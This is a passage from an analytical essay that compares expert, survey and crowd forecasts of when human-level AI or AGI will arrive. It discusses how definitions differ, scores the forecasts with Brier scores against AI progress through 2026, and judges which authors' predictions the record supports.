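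The tournament's four tests were close to those on Metaculus, but instead of building a model car, the AI had to learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, in at most 100 hours of play. 80,000 Hours treats the two definitions as the same, though the tournament's was easier. Metaculus users at the time expected AI to meet their harder definition by 2040, while the superforecasters expected it to meet the easier one by 2060, so the two groups disagreed by more than their dates suggest.

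LEAP had a majority of its panel judge the outcome, so the result depended less on one person's opinions. It asked directly for the probability of a majority, avoiding the ambiguity of its earlier question about "rapid" progress, which asked only for a share of the panel.

### Do the systems of December 2026 meet the 2012–13 definition?

Müller and Bostrom asked when machines could do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". Current AI has a better chance of meeting this definition than any other in the table, except the narrow ones about coding and research.

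The definition depends heavily on what "a typical human" means. Most people can't translate Japanese, prepare company accounts or write software, so if AI only has to outdo a person picked at random, it already does so in most professions that consist of reading, writing and calculating. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant someone who typically does the job, which is much harder to match.

On the stricter reading, AI is good at office work but not yet reliable enough. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well language models did over 6,000 text-based tasks from real occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The study projects a success rate of 88–97% on most text-based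 tasks by 2030, which would put the rate at around 75–80% at the end of 2026.

These figures make AI look more capable than it is in two ways. Mertens and colleagues chose tasks that a language model could attempt, and their projection counts work of "minimally sufficient quality", which may be worse than what a typical professional produces. A job also consists of many tasks. If AI has a 78% chance of succeeding at each of ten tasks, and its failures are independent, it will complete all ten only about 8% of the time. Human workers make mistakes too, and AI can often retry cheaply, but only if someone notices the failure.

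AI is further ahead in software. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take an expert about three hours. If that task length has since doubled every four to four and a half months, the pace Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated in April, the best systems could complete nine- or ten-hour tasks, a full day's programming, at the same success rate by December. LEAP's median expert had not expected an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks until 2030. But programmers also work on projects that last for months, and programming is only one profession.

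Physical work is the bigger obstacle. Robotics lags well behind language AI, and Brooks argues that robots still lack the sense of touch that skilled hands depend on. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home. If "most human professions" means the jobs that most people do, an AI that could do every remote job would still fall short. If it means most kinds of profession, the answer is less obvious, but specialists such as dentists, electricians and laboratory technicians also do physical work.

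Respondents in 2012–13 may not have thought much about physical work. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, only 4% chose robotics, although 35% chose "embodied systems", a related idea. Someone judging by what respondents probably pictured could therefore be more willing to count a system as HLMI than someone judging by the survey's wording.

Current systems probably don't meet that definition as worded, mainly because it includes physical work. They also fall short in many offices if they have to match a typical professional over weeks rather than hours. They would have a strong claim to meeting it if it covered only office professions and "typical human" were taken literally.

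If Müller and Bostrom had required deployment, the answer would clearly be no. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths for the American economy. Even on the extreme path, AI performs slightly less than half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and that share excludes physical work. But it measures the work AI would actually be doing, and a machine can be capable of a job long before anyone uses it for that job.

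### The argument that AGI is already here

Peter Norvig, one of the fellows who answered Etzioni's poll, thinks AGI arrived some time ago. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 *Noema* essay, he and Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued that language models are already general because they can handle a huge range of subjects and tasks, including ones nobody trained them for. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer, though it was slow and awkward by later standards.

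AGI doesn't have to be flawless, since people are general intelligences and make plenty of mistakes. The argument about AGI never seems to end, partly because anyone who treats it as an endpoint can keep changing what counts as reaching it. A researcher from 1990 who talked to a current model for an hour would probably have called it AGI.

However, breadth is different from competence. ENIAC could in principle do the same calculations as a later computer, given enough time and memory, but a language model that can't learn a new job over several months won't necessarily manage it with more time. Early in 2026, Hassabis named continuous learning as an unsolved problem, and it is one of the main things an employer expects of a new employee.

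Passing the Turing test also doesn't show that a machine is HLMI. The test was for decades the best-known standard for a thinking machine, and models can now pass for human in ordinary conversation. Müller and Bostrom thought that HLMI would very likely be able to pass a classic version of the test, but that doesn't rule out other machines passing it too.

Both sides can agree about what current systems can do but differ over whether "general" should mean broad or able to replace a worker. Either use is reasonable, but most of the forecasts in the table depend on the second. Müller and Bostrom's respondents were forecasting a machine that could do most jobs, and deciding that AGI had arrived in 2023 would not mean that such a machine existed. LEAP's experts clearly didn't think that AGI by their definition had arrived by spring 2026, since their median date was 2050, assuming it came this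 century.

### How much of the shortening is real?

Comparing forecasts with the same wording is the best way to tell a change of opinion from a change of definition. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, its surveys have used almost entirely identical questions since 2016.

| Forecast | Earlier 50% date | Later 50% date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, AI Impacts surveys | 2061 (asked in 2016) | 2047 (asked in 2023) | 14 years earlier |
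| Full automation of labour, AI Impacts surveys | 2136 (asked in 2016) | 2116 (asked in 2023) | 20 years earlier |
| HLMI, the same 49 researchers | 2062 (asked in 2016) | 2076 (asked in 2019) | 14 years later |
| Metaculus AGI | About 2070 (asked in 2020) | 2033 (asked in 2026) | About 37 years earlier |

Researchers' timelines therefore shortened by 14 to 20 years, and no change of definition can explain that. Nearly all of the shortening for HLMI came between 2022 and 2023.

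The shortening was less general than the 50% dates suggest. The 10% date for HLMI moved from 2025 to 2027. Grace and colleagues also compared the 18 narrower tasks from the 2016 survey and found that by 2023 the dates had moved later for 15 and earlier for three. Some of the later dates were unavoidable. If researchers in 2016 expected a task to be feasible by 2021, and someone in 2023 thought it still wasn't, the new date had to be later. The survey also still included tasks that AI had arguably mastered, for which respondents could only give future dates.

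The Metaculus figures show a much larger change, but they are weaker evidence. Many of the 2026 forecasters didn't take part in 2020, and the question's wording must have changed somewhat, because one of its four conditions is a programming test that dates from 2021. But the current conditions include a robot that can assemble a model car, so the 37-year fall in the forecast can't be explained by Metaculus dropping physical work.

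A change of definition can also make timelines look almost unchanged. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 2040–50 in 2012–13, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047. But the 2023 researchers were forecasting a much harder milestone, so researchers had probably become more optimistic, though the two surveys also reached different kinds of people.

Comparing the books with the forecasts of late 2026 needs the most care. *The Precipice* reported a 50% date of 2061 for HLMI, while the *AI 2027* forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Surveys with fixed wording account for 14 of those 34 years. The other 20 reflect three more years of progress, a switch from thousands of researchers to a handful of forecasters, and a much narrower event. Nobody can say exactly how many years each accounts for, but the narrower event seems to matter least for this group, because they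 thought AI able to automate all white-collar work might well arrive before 2028 too. For them, widening the event from one profession to every office job adds perhaps a year or two, though including physical work such as plumbing and surgery could add a good deal more.

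## Which authors the record supports so far

Nobody can tell yet whether any of these timelines was well calibrated, because by most definitions AGI hasn't arrived. Even its arrival in, say, 2030 wouldn't show whether a forecaster who gave it a 28% chance by then was right, since events with a 28% chance happen quite often.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, and a critic suspects that her "10%" events happen 20% of the time. If the event doesn't happen, the odds shift in the forecaster's favour by only nine to eight (0.9 to 0.8). She would need about twenty such results in a row to shift them by ten to one. There is still partial evidence about who did better, starting with the forecast dates that have already passed.

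### Early dates that have passed

Researchers at the 2009 AGI conference gave a 10% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2020. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave the same chance of HLMI by 2022, or by 2024 among the most-cited, and respondents to the 2016 survey gave it by 2025. All these dates passed without the event, but that doesn't make the forecasts failures, because someone who gives an event a 10% chance expects it not to happen nine times in ten.

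The three dates also provide little more evidence about HLMI than one would, because if it hadn't arrived by 2025, it hadn't arrived by 2022 either.

HLMI did not arrive by 2025, which slightly favours people who thought an early arrival less likely. In the 2016 survey, the average of the researchers' curves put the chance of arrival by then at 10%, while the median curve put it at 2%. The outcome favours the lower figure by only 0.98 to 0.90, which is very weak evidence. The AAAI fellows in Etzioni's poll also deserve a little credit, because none of the 80 expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived by March 2026. But this was an easy forecast, and most of Müller and Bostrom's respondents would probably have agreed with it.

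### Scoring the forecasts for 2030

The Brier score is a common way to grade a probability forecast. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Neither of the two main surveys asked for the chance of HLMI by 2030, but a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates gives a rough figure. For Müller and Bostrom, 2030 is 8 years into the 18 between 2022 and 2040. For the 2016 survey, it is 5 years into the 36 between 2025 and 2061:

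10% + (8 ÷ 18) × 40% = 27.8%

10% + (5 ÷ 36) × 40% = 15.6%

The table also includes some other forecasts. For Walsh's experts, the line runs from zero in 2017 to the 10% chance they gave for AGI by 2035. For Ord, the table assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives.

| Forecast | Chance by 2030 | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
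| Müller and Bostrom, combined | 27.8% | 0.52 | 0.077 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited | 19.2% | 0.65 | 0.037 |
| 2016 survey | 15.6% | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Walsh, AI experts | 7.2% | 0.86 | 0.005 |
| Ord | 6.7% | 0.87 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

Lower scores are better. Müller and Bostrom's respondents rank first if AGI arrives by 2030 and last if it doesn't, and the order of the others reverses too. Kurzweil gave no probability for 2029, but if his confidence amounts to 90%, he will score 0.01 if AGI arrives by then, better than everyone in the table, and 0.81 if it doesn't, worse than everyone.

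Readers who want to choose between the two main surveys today have to make their own forecast. The surveys' expected scores are equal if the true chance of AGI by 2030 is about 22%, halfway between Müller and Bostrom's 27.8% and the 2016 survey's 15.6%. The Metaculus users who gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 should therefore expect Müller and Bostrom's survey to score better, while LEAP's experts, who gave it only about a 20% chance by 2039, should expect the 2016 survey to do so.

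This comparison treats both surveys as forecasts of one event, but their definitions of HLMI differ. By 2030, expensive machines might do most jobs as well as a typical person, while no machine does every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom's group would then get a Brier score of 0.52 and the 2016 group 0.024, although their forecasts were only about 12 percentage points apart. Most of that gap would come from the definitions, so the scores would not be a fair comparison of the two groups.

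The straight line is also a simplification, and Adamczewski found that the result depends on how the answers are combined. With the median curve instead of the average, the 2016 answers give about an 8% chance by 2030, half the figure in the table.

### Tasks that came early and tasks that came late

Many of the shorter forecasts can already be checked. Bostrom remarked that a program might beat the Go champion in about a decade, which was eight years too late. This is mild evidence that his forecasts tend to be late, since it is a single forecast and was conditional.

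The 2016 survey asked about 32 tasks, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists how many years away respondents put a 50% chance of each. Six of them give a fair idea of the results:

| Task | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | About on time: a program beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | Late: robots were still slower in 2026 |
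| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | Late 2024 | About three years early |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | Early 2026 | About three years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | At least 23 years early |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals, and choose them too | About 2060 | The proving came over 30 years early; the choosing is less clear |

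The researchers' predicted dates were too late for writing, code and especially mathematics, and too early for laundry. Their definition of HLMI requires machines to do all of these tasks, so the accuracy of their HLMI forecast may depend mostly on progress in robotics. A researcher whose forecast for the Putnam competition was decades off could still be right about 2061 for HLMI.

One of their forecasts about jobs looks more likely to be wrong. Those who had studied in Europe thought it would take 80 years to automate the work of an AI researcher (2096), compared with 109 years for those who had studied in Asia (2125) and 124 for those who had studied in North America (2140). If the *AI 2027* forecasters are right about 2027, even the earliest of these dates is about seventy years too late.

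The clearest miss comes from a December 2024 survey in which AI Impacts asked over a thousand AI researchers when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the median answer as about 2054. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The announcement came 21 months after the survey, rather than the roughly 29 years implied by the median answer.

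*AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. The mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute subject expertise. The result was not a fluke. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November using the company's internal models. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly date.

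Researchers whose median was 2054 may still have given 2026 some chance. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86, and calls his estimate "woefully off". He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

The miss is good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that experts can fail to foresee an achievement shortly before it happens. It is better evidence than his stories about Wright and Fermi, because AI Impacts asked a large group the question before anyone knew the answer. It is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because a computer can check a proof, so an AI can practise mathematics and learn at once whether it was right. Few jobs offer such feedback, and mathematicians do more than prove theorems. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping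 the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, argue that the main bottleneck is now imagination, and that people must remain responsible for understanding a result and judging its value.

### Brooks marks his own predictions

Rodney Brooks, who gave Ford the latest date of anyone, has the longest public record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Eight years later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that the predictions had held up well, "though overall I was a little too optimistic".

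By mid-2026 Brooks had marked every prediction dated before 2030, including seven whose dates hadn't quite come, and 19 remained open. He explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* why he felt able to mark those seven early. For example, he had predicted that a robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would arrive no earlier than 2028, and he knew of no solid demonstration of even one of these tasks.

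Most of the predictions give only an earliest date, so they can be wrong only if the event happens sooner. His robot prediction would be correct if the robot arrived in 2028, in 2100 or never, so someone who doubted everything would do perfectly on predictions like this. The few predictions with a latest date are a harder test. He expected space companies to be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, and they aren't.

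Some of his marking is also generous. In 2018 he predicted that people would agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that next big thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. The date is impressive, but the models are a product of deep learning. He puts things that seem to have arrived much earlier than he said, but aren't what companies promised, in a category called "hemming and hawing". His main example is Waymo's driverless taxis, because people still help them remotely when they get stuck. That is a fair point about the taxis, but a forecaster can avoid a lot of misses by deciding afterwards what counts.

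Brooks's predictions about how slowly robots would spread into homes and streets would score well even under stricter grading. This supports his doubts about early dates for AGI under any definition that includes physical work. It is almost no evidence for his estimate of 2200, and his list included no predictions about mathematics, where machines advanced fastest.

### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026

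Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, looked beyond mathematics and compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies had mostly predicted slightly faster progress than occurred, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

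The table gives some forecasts from his article and one from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, score on a set of hard programming problems | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Most forecasters, METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
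| Superforecasters, combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Todd, score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 |
| *AI 2027*, yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The first row makes the experts look worse than it should because, as a reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three of them, and the new model solved five. Todd also had a stake in the result, having argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. But he marks himself down along with everyone else, and the forecasts missed in the same direction on quite different questions. The exception is the wider economy, where most forecasters correctly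 expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

A survey analysed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers a good way to check whether being right about the next year or two shows who is right about AGI. In it, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025 and said when they expected HLMI. The median forecasts were close on most of the five benchmarks. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, but the median for a test of cybersecurity skills was twenty points too low. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than the rest, though the difference could easily be chance.

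This seems to conflict with Todd's finding that sceptics did worse, but Epoch's sceptics were only mildly sceptical. Half of the 421 respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so the survey tested almost no one with a date as late as 2093, the median among Ford's interviewees. Together, the results suggest that people who expected slow progress have done badly since 2024, and that nobody can yet use such forecasts to choose between 2030 and 2040. A forecaster may also predict every benchmark correctly and still think, as Erdil did, that benchmarks reveal little about real jobs.

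The most aggressive forecasts have instead been too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 75%, a year of the scenario takes sixteen months. Their revenue figure in the table was too low, but they expected most other things too soon. Their error was still smaller than that of most people, who expected progress to be slower than it was.

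Well-known forecasters have done worse on a simple count. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven high-profile public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September came true. The four misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most high-profile predictions, which are likely to be extreme, and it counts a forecast that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd would call it slightly optimistic.

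### Which way the estimates moved

A well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her own next revision. If she gives AGI a 20% chance by 2040 but is sure that next year's models will persuade her to say 30%, she should say 30% already. She can reasonably see a 40% chance of rising to 35% and a 60% chance of falling to 10%, because these average out at her present figure:

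0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%

By this standard, Hassabis's remark that he is "updating nearer and nearer" is a warning sign. If he expects to keep doing so, he should move his estimate now to where he expects it to end up. But a run of revisions in one direction doesn't prove that someone was badly calibrated. If AGI is coming in 2029, even a perfect forecaster would mostly revise her probability of that upward from now on. When a dozen people moved their estimates earlier after ChatGPT, they were reacting to the same news, so their revisions are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent cases.

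The rule applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed year. A 50% date, by contrast, should move later if AGI hasn't arrived and there is no other news. Linear interpolation between the dates given by Müller and Bostrom's respondents puts the chance of HLMI by 2026 at about 19%. Someone who had learned nothing since 2013 except that HLMI hadn't arrived would now spread the remaining 81% over later years, which would move her 50% date from 2040 to about 2048. A forecaster who still says 2040 has therefore become more optimistic about how soon HLMI will arrive.

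AI Impacts' surveys look less erratic by this measure. In 2016, the straight line gave about a 34% chance of HLMI by 2047. The 2023 survey put that chance at 50%, a rise of 16 percentage points. For a calibrated forecaster who starts at 34%, the squares of all revisions, including the last one to 0 or 1, should add up on average to 0.34 × 0.66, or 0.22. The square of 0.16 is 0.026, about a ninth of that, so the researchers haven't moved more than good forecasters might. Grace and colleagues also found that the dates for most of the narrower tasks moved later over the same period, so the researchers weren't simply expecting everything sooner.

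Hinton and LeCun have both moved their estimates a long way since Ford interviewed them, but only Hinton had allowed for such a change. His 2023 range fits inside the one he gave Ford, while LeCun's newer date is 34 years before the start of his original range. Kokotajlo has moved his estimate later once and earlier several times, which is roughly what the rule would lead us to expect. Kurzweil has kept his 2029 date since 1999, and it's hard to believe that nothing in those 27 years justified changing it by even a year.

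### Verdicts on the authors

| Author | Verdict so far | Strength | Definition it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Right to allow for both early and very late dates | Moderate | HLMI as most professions |
| Armstrong | Right to distrust confident dates | Moderate | Human-level AI, loosely defined |
| Tegmark | Right to stress disagreement | Weak | AGI, left to the people polled |
| Kurzweil | Early date much more plausible than it looked in 2018 | Moderate for the Turing test, weak for AGI | Conversation, or everything people can do |
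| Hanson | Wrong to assume a constant pace | Fairly strong | Human level in most subfields |
| Russell | Right about unpredictability; eighty years looks long | Moderate | Superintelligence |
| Ord | Even chance within a century probably too low | Weak | AI smarter than humanity |
| Mitchell | Wrong about what machines could learn from online text | Strong, but only for language | Translation and reading |
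| Marcus | Wrong about mathematics; doubts about 2029 still open | Strong for mathematics, weak for AGI | His five tasks |
| Brooks | Right about robots; 2200 untested | Moderate for robots | Physical work |
| Yudkowsky | Right that experts can miss what is close | Moderate | None, since he gave no date |

There is nothing to score in the books by Shanahan, Christian and Brockman, which offered no forecast of their own.

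Of the book authors who discussed dates in any detail, Bostrom has the most support from the record so far. His broad 2014 forecast would have prepared a reader for the state of AI in 2026, and also for HLMI taking another fifty years after that. A forecast that wide is hard to get wrong, but most of Ford's interviewees could also have given a wide range four years later, when there was more evidence, and they gave a single year instead. More than half of them chose 2080 or later.

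Kurzweil predicted AGI by 2029, which he defined as AI that can do everything people can do. If he is right, he will deserve more credit than anyone else here, because he named the year when almost nobody agreed with him. So far, the evidence strongly supports only the conversational part of his prediction, since models can already pass for human in ordinary conversation. The slow progress of robots counts against the rest. He gave no probability, so if he is wrong, nobody will know whether he was slightly unlucky or badly overconfident.

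Hanson's date does not arrive until the 2200s, but the reasoning behind it has already failed. He assumed that progress would continue at about its old speed, but in mathematics alone, AI went from school contests to the Riemann hypothesis in little more than a year. His advice to ask people about the work they know best also looks weaker, because in 2016 AI researchers predicted that their own work would be automated later than almost anything else.

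Russell's and Ord's estimates are harder to judge. AGI arriving in 2030 would count only mildly against Ord, because his even chance within a century allowed for an early arrival. Russell's "eighty years" left readers badly prepared for 2026 unless they also remembered his warning that a breakthrough could come overnight.

Among the sceptics, Mitchell and Marcus were wrong to doubt what machines could do with language and mathematics, while Brooks has so far been right to doubt what they could do with their hands. Marcus can point to a better record over shorter periods. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counts sixteen of his seventeen most confident predictions for 2025 as correct, and he predicts that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. *AI 2027* forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slows down. Both forecasts could be right, because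 a machine that does AI research better than anyone might still be unable to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
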